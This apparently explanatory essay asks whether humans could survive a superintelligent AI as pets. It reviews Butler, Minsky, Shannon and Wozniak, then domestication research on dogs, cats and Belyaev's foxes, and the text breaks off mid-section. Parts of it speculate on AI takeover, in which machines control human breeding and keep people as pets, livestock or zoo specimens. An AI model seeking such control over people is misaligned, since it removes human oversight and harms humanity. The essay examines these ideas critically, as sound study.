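# Could humans survive superintelligent AI as pets? The domestication analogy

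## What the comparison with pets claims, and who has made it

The domestication analogy is an argument about how humans might fare alongside an artificial intelligence far more capable than they are. Thousands of years ago, some wolves came to live near humans, who could out-plan them in almost any contest. Those wolves' descendants, dogs, now live in people's homes, and cats and dogs number in the hundreds of millions. People who find this encouraging reason that a weaker species doesn't have to match a stronger one to live beside it, and that humans might one day live as dogs do now, in a world run by machines.

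The comparison concerns a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on old AI forecasts, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

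Neither definition covers what such a machine would want, and the comparison with pets depends on that. Philosophers distinguish valuing a thing terminally, for itself, from valuing it instrumentally, for what it helps to get. A shepherd who would give up his dog once he sold his sheep values the dog instrumentally, while a family that pays for surgery on an old dog that has never worked values it terminally. Most real attachments to animals are probably a mixture, but the instrumental part lasts only until something else does the job better or more cheaply.

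### Butler's letter

The comparison is older than electronic computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter is dated 13 June, and a 1935 retrospective in the same newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines* in the archive Papers Past, gives that as the publication date.

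Butler applies Darwin's theory, then less than four years in print, to machinery. He argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. In his account, the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century much as a small modern animal descends from a large extinct one. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects that power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He predicts that humans will eventually be to machines what "the horse and the dog are to man", and that they will survive and probably be better off tame than they were wild.

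Butler gives two reasons why the machines would be kind. The first is that people, he thinks, treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well on the whole. He even claims that meat-eating has added more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. The second is that machines need people to build, feed and mend them, and to break up dead machines for parts. If humanity vanished, he says, the machines would be in at least as much trouble as the British would be without their livestock.

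This second reason depends entirely on people being useful to the machines, and Butler, who gave the earliest version of the argument, already saw that this usefulness could end. He writes that the machines need people until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He adds that machinery already helps to make machinery, though he supposes that anything like a marriage between steam engines is very remote.

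The last recommendation in Butler's letter is "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, which may surprise people who quote the comforting part. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, since the letter is full of mock solemnity and closes by presenting its subject to the local Philosophical Society free of charge. In *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of the letter, Butler attributes the hope to other people. A fictional author he quotes complains that many seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future", and reports that they give the same excuse as the letter, that man will continue to exist and will probably be better off. Some recent readers share the letter's alarm. When it circulated on social media in January 2025, as TechSpot reported, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy took it to show that the question of pausing or stopping AI was more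 than 161 years old.

### Minsky and Shannon

The most famous modern version is the sentence "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," from Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970). The article appeared in the 20 November issue of Life (1970) and is about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Near the end, Darrach attributes the sentence to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT. Just before it, Darrach has Minsky warn that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would live on only as long as the machines allowed it.

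In context, the line offers very little comfort. It belongs to a passage about a computer that runs a country's economy or its nuclear defences and comes to rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. According to Darrach, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything a society needs to survive. Being kept as pets is the mild outcome if people fail to do so.

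It is uncertain whether Minsky said it, and Muehlhauser collects serious reasons for doubt. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind Shakey, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, although Darrach describes watching the robot at work. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. However, the denials that Muehlhauser gives in detail concern a different sentence, a forecast of machines with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and none of them singles out the remark about pets.

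The line therefore has only one source, and a poor one. The worry behind it does fit what Minsky published under his own name. In Scientific American in 1966, he left open whether people could keep "some sort of control" over machines able to improve themselves, and he expected the arrival of intellectually superior beings to change human life utterly in either case. He may also have said the words as a joke. The journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that before he visited Minsky in 1993, a former associate asked him to check whether Minsky meant any outrageous remark he made, and advised that "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it".

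The quotation has since changed. American Heritage (2001) quotes Minsky as saying, apparently in 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which removes the slim hope in the earlier version. The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases an argument about freedom on the *Life* version.

A quotation in circulation from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, joins remarks he made in answer to two different questions. In it, he pictures a time when humans will be to robots what dogs are to humans and adds that he is rooting for the machines, which makes him sound as if he welcomed his own replacement. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, prints the interview with its questions. Liversidge asked whether Shannon found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon said no, he was rooting for machines and always had been. (His wife Betty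 remarked that this makes some people very angry.) Some questions later, Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, that he saw no limit to what machines could do, and that at some time in the future "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

Shannon mentions the dog in an answer about friendship, and attaches neither fear nor promise to it. Asked about chess, he had said he didn't know whether machines would replace people. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a visit in 1989, reports that he doubted machines "would take over". The surviving text of the interview is a reprint that differs slightly from what *Omni* magazine ran in August 1987, so the magazine may have brought the two remarks closer together. The merged version was circulating by March 2001, when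 Fehlinger (2001) sent it to a mailing list after Shannon's death, in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*. On 29 August 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* ran the merged sentence as a warning about superintelligent AI, although the article introduces it with the idea that an advanced AI might live harmoniously with a humanity that served it.

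### Wozniak changes his mind

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak used the pet comparison as both a warning and a comfort within about three months. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans, "no question". Entis, in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, quotes him wondering whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants underfoot. He also expected fast-thinking machines to get rid of slow humans to run companies more efficiently, and Sophos' *Will artificial intelligence keep humans as pets* (2015) adds that he had begun to imagine being treated as a pet.

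By June, Wozniak was telling a technology forum in Austin, Texas, that AI would "turn out really good for humans" and that it would be hundreds of years before machines could take charge, Fortune (2015) reported. He now presented being a pet as desirable, saying "We want to be the family pet" and be looked after all the time, according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He had started feeding his own dog filet steak and chicken, on the principle of treating others as he would want to be treated.

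Wozniak gave three reasons why very intelligent machines would treat people well. They would know that they had to keep nature, which includes humans. They would realise that they needed people. And they would help because people were "the gods originally", the ones who made them. The second reason is Butler's argument again, with the same weakness. The other two have almost nothing to do with dogs, since people don't keep dogs to conserve nature and wolves didn't create people. Wozniak uses the happy family pet as his model but supports it with causes that played no part in producing family pets.

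### The argument in steps

None of these speakers sets out a complete argument, though Butler comes close. Put together from what they say, it runs as follows.

1. Humans gained complete power over some animals.
2. Those animals survive, and often live well.
3. They do so because humans found them useful, docile or appealing.
4. Humans could stand in the same relation to a superintelligence.
5. So humans could survive a superintelligence.

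Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history that anyone can check against the findings of archaeologists, geneticists and historians. Step 1 is limited to "some animals" because people have also had complete power over animals that they wiped out. Power alone therefore can't explain why dogs are still here. Step 3 explains it by usefulness, appeal and docility, which play different roles. Usefulness gives a keeper (whoever controls another creature's food, movement, breeding and death) an instrumental reason to keep an animal. Appeal can give a terminal reason, since people who are charmed by a kitten want the kitten to be all right. Docility, a heritable calmness around people together with ease of handling, isn't much of a reason to keep an animal, but it means that someone who already has a reason can do so with less effort and risk.

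Step 4 extends the argument from animals to humans, and its phrase "the same relation" combines two claims. The first is that a superintelligence might hold as much power over people as people hold over dogs. This is easy to imagine, and people who fear superintelligence say it too. The second is that a superintelligence would have something like whatever made people want dogs around. If step 3 is right about the cause, step 4 holds only if a superintelligence has some use for humans, some liking for them, or another motive with the same effect. A reader can accept all of the history and still reject the argument at this step.

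The conclusion that humans "could survive" is also weaker than it may sound. It means only that a much more capable species does not always destroy a less capable one, without giving a probability of survival, and a single example, such as dogs living with humans, is enough to show that. Wozniak's "really good for humans" is a forecast, so it needs some reason to expect that a superintelligence would have the motives that step 4 only supposes it might have.

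### Four questions inside the word "survive"

There is a further looseness in the word "survive". Someone can settle one matter with it and seem to have settled four.

Most people who compare humans to pets are asking whether a superintelligence would keep any humans at all, because the alternative is extinction. Survival in this sense is worth having, but the superintelligence would only need to keep one breeding colony to provide it.

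Whether a superintelligence would keep humans is a separate question from how many it would keep. The size of a kept population depends on what the keeper wants. Dogs are numerous, but the number of horses fell steeply once engines took over their work. In December 2026, Elon Musk compared humanity's future to small groups of chimpanzees, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*. Those chimpanzees are not pets, but the comparison also involves a small population. If ten thousand people lived on under a superintelligence, the species would have survived, but nearly everyone alive today could still have died in the process.

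Humans who survived as pets might also change over generations. The wolves that first hung around human camps live on only through their descendants, some of which, like dachshunds, look very different from wolves. Butler expected man to last under the machines and "even to improve", but he did not say by whose standard.

The last part of the comparison is control. A pet's keeper decides what it eats, where it goes, whether it breeds and often when it dies, and a kind keeper has as much control as a cruel one. Minsky, if the quotation is his, was referring to this control when he spoke of surviving at the machines' sufferance. Wozniak described the same arrangement as having somebody take care of him all the time. The two could agree about how many humans there would be and how well they would eat, and still disagree about whether those humans were lucky.

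## Taming, domestication and pet-keeping are different things

Biologists distinguish between taming, domestication and pet-keeping, but Butler and Wozniak both conflate them. Butler wrote of horses, dogs, cattle and sheep as if people kept them all on the same terms, and Wozniak went straight from talking about owning a dog to talking about being one. Taming happens to one animal during its own life. It learns to tolerate people, but its young have to learn this for themselves. Domestication happens to a whole line, through a lasting relationship in which one species manages another's survival and reproduction and so changes its heritable traits. A pet is an animal that someone keeps mainly for company or pleasure rather than for work or food, whether its ancestors were wild or domesticated.

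An animal can be tame, domesticated or a pet without being the other two. In *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication*, Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien (2009) give the examples of the Spanish fighting bull, which is domesticated but not tame, and the hand-raised cheetah, which is tame but not domesticated and might also be a pet. Even an animal from a line bred for tameness has to get used to people before it is tame, according to *Searching where the treasure is*, a paper on how people and animals became companions. People can partly tame individual wolves without making wolves a tame species.

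If a superintelligence took over and kept some of the people alive today, they could be tame and they could be pets, but they would not be domesticated, because no machine has bred their ancestors. They would be like tame cheetahs rather than Labradors. Domestication would come much later, if at all. Foxes strongly selected for friendliness took ten to fifteen generations to become tame by inheritance. At 25 years per generation, that would take humans 250 to 375 years, though a machine that edited human genes directly might not have to wait that long.

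### Does a domestic animal need a keeper?

Biologists disagree about what domestication is. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, describes it as a co-evolutionary process that grows out of a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. One species, the domesticator, builds an environment in which it manages the other's survival and reproduction to get resources or services. The domesticator doesn't have to be human, because Purugganan wanted the definition to include farming insects, such as ants that tend fungi or aphids. He doubts that humans are domesticated, because no other species has controlled their reproduction.

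Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment made by human activity. Their definition doesn't require a keeper. They consider a population domestic once it can't sustain itself outside such an environment. House sparrows and bed bugs therefore count as domestic, but horses don't, because they can live and breed without people.

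They reject control as the criterion mainly because between 76 and 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control. They also object to requiring mutual benefit, because it is hard to prove. Cattle gave people food, but the measles virus most likely came from a cattle disease. The biologist Eben Gering told National Geographic that ecologists already call an animal that depends fully on human surroundings an "obligate synanthrope", and that he wasn't sure what the new definition added. Lord replied that this dependence is the fundamental thing about domestication, so the two terms should coincide.

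*Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines domestication even more broadly, as any heritable change in a population that results from interactions with humans. This includes changes in garden weeds, birds that visit feeders and animals that have become smaller because people hunted the large ones. The definition may suit archaeologists, who want to avoid prejudging how domestication began, but it doesn't distinguish a kept species from a persecuted one.

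Under Purugganan's definition, a domestic species benefits its keeper, who therefore has a reason to keep the species going. A species that is domestic under Lord's definition may have no one with a reason to protect it. It depends on an environment that others made for their own purposes, and it may be a pest there. A population can also become domestic without doing anything new. Western honey bees nest in both hollow trees and buildings, and Lord and colleagues point out that they would become dependent on people if their native habitat disappeared and they found no other.

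Lord's definition, as worded, excludes humans, but the same relation could hold between humans and machines. People might become unable to live outside a world run by machines, either because the machines looked after them or because there was nowhere else left to live. The hopeful comparison with pets fits only the first case, because owners look after their pets.

### Three routes into human company

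Melinda Zeder's *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012) distinguishes three routes by which animals became domestic. Sheep took the prey pathway, which Larson and Fuller reconstruct in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (2014). In their account, people first hunted the animals, then began to manage the remaining ones when game ran short. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent were preferentially killing young males of several species and letting females live to breed. Managing wild game turned into managing herds, and eventually into controlling what the animals ate and which ones mated. The hunters wanted a steadier supply of meat, and probably none of them set out to produce a domestic sheep.

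People domesticated hamsters through the directed pathway, the only one that starts with a plan to domesticate an animal. It requires people who already have domestic animals and can imagine adding another. Larson and Fuller report that the world's pet hamsters descend from a single brother and sister taken from the Syrian Desert in 1930. Most of the animals domesticated in the past few hundred years, including most small pets, were domesticated this way.

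The commensal pathway begins when animals come to live off human leftovers, or off the mice that the leftovers attract. Animals that are calmer around people get more to eat. Over generations, the population near people comes to differ from the one that stays away. People find a use for the animals and begin to control their breeding only after that. Guinea pigs probably came to Andean kitchens this way. The host doesn't have to be human, and *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a fish as the domesticator. The prey and directed pathways, by contrast, depend on intentional behaviour that researchers have seen only in humans.

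How an animal came to be domesticated does not determine how people will treat it later. Chickens, like dogs, came by the commensal pathway. Rice farming attracted their ancestors, the red junglefowl, and Lord and colleagues note that people took more than 500 years to start eating chickens regularly. Nearly all chickens today are raised for food. Even if humans followed the dog's route with a superintelligent AI, it might not go on treating them as pets.

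### What the evidence says about dogs and cats

Dogs are the standard example of the commensal pathway, but bones provide little evidence of how they were domesticated. Early dog skeletons look almost exactly like wolf skeletons, and behaviour, which probably changed first, doesn't fossilise. In 1907, Francis Galton supposed that hunter-gatherers had caught wolf pups and raised them. Driscoll and colleagues combine his idea with scavenging. In their account, the less fearful wolves came to hunting camps for scraps and proved useful by barking at intruders, and people later adopted pups from these calmer wolves.

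LMU Munich announced in 2026 that researchers had used DNA to confirm that remains from Pınarbaşı in Türkiye, about 15,800 years old, and Gough's Cave in Britain, about 14,300 years old, belonged to dogs. This moved the oldest direct evidence of dogs back by more than 5,000 years. In *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, Bergström and colleagues (2026) analysed 216 dog and wolf remains and found that a 14,200-year-old dog from Kesslerloch in Switzerland shared ancestry with later dogs all over the world. Europe's earliest dogs therefore didn't come entirely from a separate domestication.

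These dates make dogs thousands of years older than farming. That doesn't fit easily with the familiar picture of wolves around a village rubbish heap, because the people who first lived with dogs moved about. Wolves also kept interbreeding with early dogs, which should have blurred the differences between them. Larson and Fuller answer with a case from North America, where one wolf population migrates with the caribou it eats and another stays in the forest. The two meet for part of the year and sometimes interbreed, yet they remain distinct in their genes and colouring. Wolves that followed human hunters could have diverged from other wolves in the same way, so the commensal account of dogs is possible. The genomes don't rule out Galton's pups, because researchers can use them to identify which animals were dogs but not how the first ones came to live with people.

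Cats fit the pathway better, largely because it is hard to see why anyone would have chosen them. Driscoll and colleagues point out that wildcats live alone, defend territories, eat almost nothing but meat and don't perform tasks on command. They also doubt that cats were much good as mousers, and infer that people simply tolerated them. In 2009 they placed the start of this process in the first farming settlements of the Near East. Archaeologists long assumed that farmers then brought cats with them into Europe.

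Genetic evidence has since overturned that assumption. *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* (De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues, 2025) presents 87 ancient and modern cat genomes, drawn from a larger study of 225 cats at 97 sites. Earlier researchers relied on mitochondrial DNA, which cats inherit only from their mothers, and found an African type in cats from south-east Europe and Anatolia between 9,500 and 6,300 years old. Using full genomes, De Martino and colleagues found that these animals were European wildcats with some African wildcat ancestors. Domestic cats reached Europe only about 2,000 years ago, from North Africa.

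It is again uncertain where cats became domestic, with the Levant, Egypt and other parts of the African wildcat's range all possible. Joris Peters, a co-author of the study, suggests in SNSB's *Later than expected*, a release from Bavaria's natural history collections, that wildcats settled in grain-growing villages and ports for the rodents and the fishing waste. This conjecture keeps the commensal pathway but places it in a different location. The team plans to sample Egyptian mummies next, according to Archaeology's *Genetic Study Offers New Thoughts on Cat Domestication* (2025). The study also showed that Sardinia's wild-living cats descend from North African wildcats that people probably brought to the island some 2,200 years ago, so an ancient cat found on an island was not necessarily domestic.

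Experiments can't yet fill the gap. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* notes that deliberate breeding of foxes, rats and mink has shown what changes the directed pathway can produce, but that the commensal pathway had not been explored.

### Awkward animals

A species can evidently be useful to people for more than two thousand years without becoming domesticated. People have used working elephants since well before Hannibal's wars but have seldom controlled their breeding. *The Australian dingo* quotes the geographer Jared Diamond's description of these elephants as "just tamed wild individuals".

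Tigers, gorillas and polar bears breed readily in zoos, and keepers decide which animals mate. But Lord and colleagues explain that the managers of conservation programmes plan matings to preserve genetic diversity and limit the effects of selection. The managers are therefore trying to prevent the changes that make up domestication. Battery hens, by contrast, are fully domesticated but are not kept as pets.

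Farmyard cats that nobody owns are harder to classify. Lord and colleagues class them as domestic, citing a 4,000-night camera survey of a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms that recorded cats only at farms still in use. In Australia's Gibson Desert, however, cats sustain themselves without people, so on Lord's definition the same species is domestic in one place and not in another. Spengler and colleagues would call the desert cats domesticated too, arguing that evolution doesn't run backwards. If domestication means management, these cats are best described as coming from a domesticated line but having no keeper.

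The same goes for the world's many street dogs. Most dogs have no one directly in charge of their lives, and some populations thrive despite determined efforts to cull or sterilise them. The large number of dogs alive makes the hopeful comparison attractive, but it is a poor measure of how many dogs people have chosen to look after.

### Which kind of keeping would it be?

People who imagine humans living on under a superintelligence have quite different arrangements in mind. The animal cases help to sort them.

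| Human future | Nearest animal case | Who decides on breeding | What the superintelligence would have to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reserve | Wild animals in a national park | The humans | That the species, or the place, carry on |
| Zoo | Captive tigers and gorillas | The keeper, to limit change | Specimens to study, display or hold in reserve |
| Livestock | Battery hens | The keeper, to raise output | Something that humans produce |
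| Household pet | A hand-raised cheetah at first, dogs much later | Usually the keeper | Company or pleasure |
| Life on the margins | Street dogs | The humans | Nothing, so long as it doesn't remove them |

Wozniak's argument that machines would know they had to preserve nature supports comparing humans to wild animals on a reserve. Humans kept this way would be neither tame nor domesticated, and if the reserve were large enough, they might hardly notice their keeper in daily life. Butler's argument that machines need people to build and feed them supports a comparison to livestock, or perhaps to working elephants.

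One advantage of a zoo over a home is that zookeepers try to keep a species as it is, so humans in a well-run zoo might still resemble us by the time pet humans had changed a great deal. But Lord and colleagues note that captive populations often need a steady supply of newcomers from outside, and if the only humans left were in the zoo, there would be none to bring in.

Hardly anyone hopes humans will live like street dogs, though this arrangement requires the least from the superintelligence. It wouldn't have to be fond of humans or have any use for them. Humans could survive as long as they had enough to live on and the superintelligence didn't bother to get rid of them.

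### A sudden takeover and a slow one

Wolves could live off the meat humans left on carcasses because both ate the same game. Cats could eat the mice in human grain stores. A superintelligence doesn't eat, and the waste from its data centres and factories would be mostly heat and worn-out equipment. After a sudden takeover, people would have food only if the machines left the farms and the supply of fuel and water alone, or chose to provide for people.

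The host also has to be tolerant. Villagers could put up with wildcats because the cats were almost no burden to them. People long persecuted wolves that competed with them for prey or took their livestock. In this respect, humans who had just lost control of the world would look more like the wolves. They would use land and energy that the machines might want, and some of them would presumably try to regain control or build a rival machine.

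Domestication can be slow. Early pigs in western Eurasia may also have started out as scavengers, and their bones suggest that domestication took at least 3,000 years. *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* describes each stage of a pathway as a hurdle at which the relation can fail, and lists more hurdles on the commensal pathway than on the directed one. A takeover that lasted months or years would be too short for this process. But a superintelligence that wanted humans around wouldn't need the slow route. Like the people who fetched the hamsters, it could consult the whole history of domestication, then pick a few humans and breed from them.

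A slow growth in human dependence on machines would be more like the way wolves became dogs. Suppose machines gradually came to run most of the economy, and people lived on a share of what it produced. That share could be a tiny part of the total and still be plenty for people, as scraps were for the wolves. Tolerance would be easy early on, while people were still useful and the machines were not yet strong enough to do without them. Because the change would be gradual, both sides would have time to adjust.

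For people, though, most of that adjustment would be learned. Spengler and colleagues distinguish changes within a lifetime from heritable ones, and a few decades of reliance on machines would mainly produce changes of the first kind, such as new habits, lost skills, and children who had never seen anyone run a farm without AI. This is closer to taming a whole society than to domesticating it, but it could still leave people unable to manage alone long before any AI influenced who had children with whom.

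Such people would also depend on their host's way of life staying the same. When hunter-gatherers in the Levant began to settle down, at the start of the Natufian period, house mice moved in and displaced the local Macedonian mice. When the people later became more mobile again, the house mice lost the ground they had gained, even though nobody had turned against them.

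## What domestication selected for: tameness, usefulness and appeal

According to the hopeful argument, dogs and cats survived because humans found them docile, useful or appealing. If so, animals with more of these qualities should have left more offspring near people, and their descendants should differ measurably from their wild relatives. Evidence on tameness comes from a breeding experiment that began in 1959. Evidence on usefulness comes mostly from the genes and skulls of dogs, and evidence on appeal comes from a few small studies of dogs' faces.

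### Breeding foxes for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started the experiment at an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He had noticed that very different domestic mammals tend to share odd features, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, and he suspected a single cause. He reasoned that an animal living among people had, above all, to be calm around them, so domestication must have begun as selection for temperament. Breeding for temperament changes the hormones and brain chemistry behind it, and because these also help steer early development, he expected the animals' bodies to change too.

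He tested the idea on silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox. In *Early Canid Domestication*, Trut (1999) describes the method she and Belyaev used. They began with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenter did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead, and repeated both tests monthly until the pup was six or seven months old.

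The team gave each fox a final score at sexual maturity. Class III foxes fled or bit. Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, some pups also whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team added a higher class for them, the "domesticated elite".

In the years before 1999, the team typically let no more than 4 or 5% of the male foxes and about 20% of the females breed. Elite foxes made up only 2% of the sixth generation, as Trut recalls in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. They made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

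The team didn't train the foxes, and most of them lived in cages with only brief, timed human contact, so getting used to people is unlikely to fully explain their tameness. The team also gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between vixens that reacted differently to people. From these studies they estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter.

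That is plenty for a strict breeder to work with. In the standard formula, the change in one generation equals the heritable share of the variation multiplied by the gap between the chosen parents' average and their whole generation's average. If all of that 35% passes from parent to pup, each generation's average moves about a third of the way towards the average of the foxes the breeder picked.

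Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the tame ones did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to bond with humans. After 12 generations, the resting level of stress hormones in the tame foxes' blood was just over half that of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, it had halved again.

Tameness did little to protect the foxes, though they were about as friendly as a fox can be and their keepers liked them. Trut writes about them with obvious affection and describes the ones raised as pets as devoted. Yet the institute used to cover most of its expenses by selling the pelts of foxes culled from the breeding herd. The herd numbered 700 in 1996. Two years later, during Russia's economic crisis, the team had no money for fox food or wages and cut it to 100.

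### The domestication syndrome

The foxes also began to look different, as Belyaev had predicted. Between the eighth and tenth generations, some lost pigment in patches, which in certain cases formed a white star on the face. Floppy ears and curled tails came next. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or jaws that didn't meet properly. These features were still uncommon in 1999. Trut puts most of them at between a few animals per hundred and a few per ten thousand.

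Darwin had described a similar collection of traits in domestic mammals in 1868, and biologists now call it the domestication syndrome. *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014) includes docility, white patches, floppy or smaller ears, shorter muzzles, smaller teeth and brains, curly tails, more frequent breeding and juvenile behaviour that lasts into adulthood. People have no need for some of these traits, such as curly tails in pigs.

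Their explanation starts with the neural crest, a set of stem cells that forms along the back of the early embryo and then spreads through the body. Some of these cells become pigment cells. Others form parts of the skull, jaws, teeth and ears, or the inner part of the adrenal glands, which help produce the body's reaction to fear. On this hypothesis, when people breed only from the calmest animals, they choose some that are calm because slightly fewer neural crest cells reached their adrenal glands, leaving the glands smaller and less active. Their young would inherit the shortage, which would also affect the other tissues that the cells supply.

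White fur appears on the paws, belly and tail tip because the fewest pigment cells get that far. Smaller teeth and shorter jaws come about the same way, without anyone selecting for them. Wilkins and colleagues expect dozens of genes to be involved, each with a small effect, since an embryo that loses one of the main neural crest genes altogether often dies. The explanation for white fur fits well with Trut's finding that in foxes with the gene behind the white star, the forerunners of the pigment cells reach the affected skin about two days late. The delay may kill the cells.

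If the hypothesis is true, a keeper who bred animals only for calmness would also change their faces and coats without meaning to. The fox experiment was its best support because it seemed to show the full set of domestication traits appearing under selection for tameness alone.

### What the Canadian farms had already done

Wilkins and colleagues describe the foxes that founded Belyaev's experiment as effectively wild, from farms where nobody had attempted domestication. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s and selected for behaviour as well as coats. Mitochondrial DNA from all 24 of the experiment's foxes that were tested matched Canadian foxes. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the trade, holding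 one of his foxes in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a fur-farm industry in Russia.

Belyaev and Trut both disclosed that the founders came from fur farms, and Trut added that they were already tamer than wild foxes. Many later accounts still describe the experiment as starting with wild foxes, and Belyaev contributed to the mistake by calling his unselected foxes "wild controls". The foxes' origin matters for the syndrome because the island's foxes already had white markings, which breeders had deliberately selected, and occasionally floppy ears.

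Lord and colleagues propose that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it passes three tests. It must appear, or become much more common, when selection for tameness begins. It must be significantly more common in the selected animals than in others. And among the selected animals, the tamer ones must be more likely to have it. The figures they collected for the Russian foxes are below.

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes | Already seen on Canadian farms? |
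|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Not known |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The gap in white patches is large, but Lord and colleagues point out that both groups descend from few animals, so chance alone could have produced it. They also found no data on whether the tamer foxes were the ones with the patches. They looked at dogs, cats, goats, pigs, rabbits, rats and mice, and found no species in which these traits passed all three tests. Many of the supposed signs of domestication turned up only in modern breeds. Domestic cats' skulls, for example, are indistinguishable in shape from those of African wildcats.

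Other biologists objected within months. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the tests too restrictive because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, argued that the evaluation "comes up short". Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) answered in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* that the syndrome is an attractive hypothesis that still needs evidence.

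Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, reject the neural crest explanation as a unified account of domestication. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes the traits domesticated animals share to changes in reproduction.

The critics seem to be right that the foxes can't be used to prove the syndrome, because several of its traits were present before the experiment. The result about tameness is much better supported, and Lord and colleagues accept that there are inherited differences between the selected foxes and the others. But Belyaev was selecting for friendliness that Canadian breeders had already made more common, which helps explain why the foxes became tame so quickly. When his institute tried to domesticate wild-caught river otters, only eight out of 50 contributed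 to the next generation, and the team eventually gave up.

### Raccoons and rubbish

Researchers can look for the syndrome in urban raccoons, which nobody has bred. Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, reasoned that raccoons living off city rubbish are in roughly the same position as the first dogs and cats. If city life favours calm animals and calmness brings the syndrome with it, city raccoons should have shorter snouts than country ones.

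The team downloaded 105,722 photographs of raccoons from iNaturalist, a website where people post pictures of wildlife, and kept one per contributor to avoid counting the same animal twice. Only 249 of the remaining 19,495 showed a head clearly in profile, 211 from urban counties and 38 from rural ones. Because the photographs had no scale, the team measured each snout as a fraction of the distance from nose to ear. Overall, urban snouts were 3.56% shorter than rural ones. In the 172 pictures taken since 2020, a difference remained after the team allowed for climate and latitude.

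The effect is small and the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the statistical model accounted for only about 5% of the variation in snout length. When the researchers all measured the same 13 pictures, their agreement was 68%. Most importantly, nobody tested whether the city raccoons were any tamer.

Studies of other species offer some support. Parsons, Rigg and colleagues (2020), in *Skull morphology diverges between urban and rural populations of red foxes*, found that foxes in London tend to have shorter, wider muzzles and smaller braincases than foxes from the surrounding area. But *Body Size and Cranial Shape Differentiation in Urban and Rural House Mice* reports that city mice in three American metropolitan areas are smaller than country mice, and that size explains far more of the variation in their skulls than habitat does. Body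 size could also explain the raccoons' snouts, and photographs without a scale can't rule that out.

### Usefulness

A tame animal is easier to live with, but it isn't necessarily useful. Dogs came to do many jobs, and *Morphological and Metric Analysis of Medieval Dog Remains from Wolin, Poland* lists hunting, herding, guarding, transport and warfare among them. Cats are said to have earned their place by killing mice, although Driscoll and colleagues doubt that they were much good at it.

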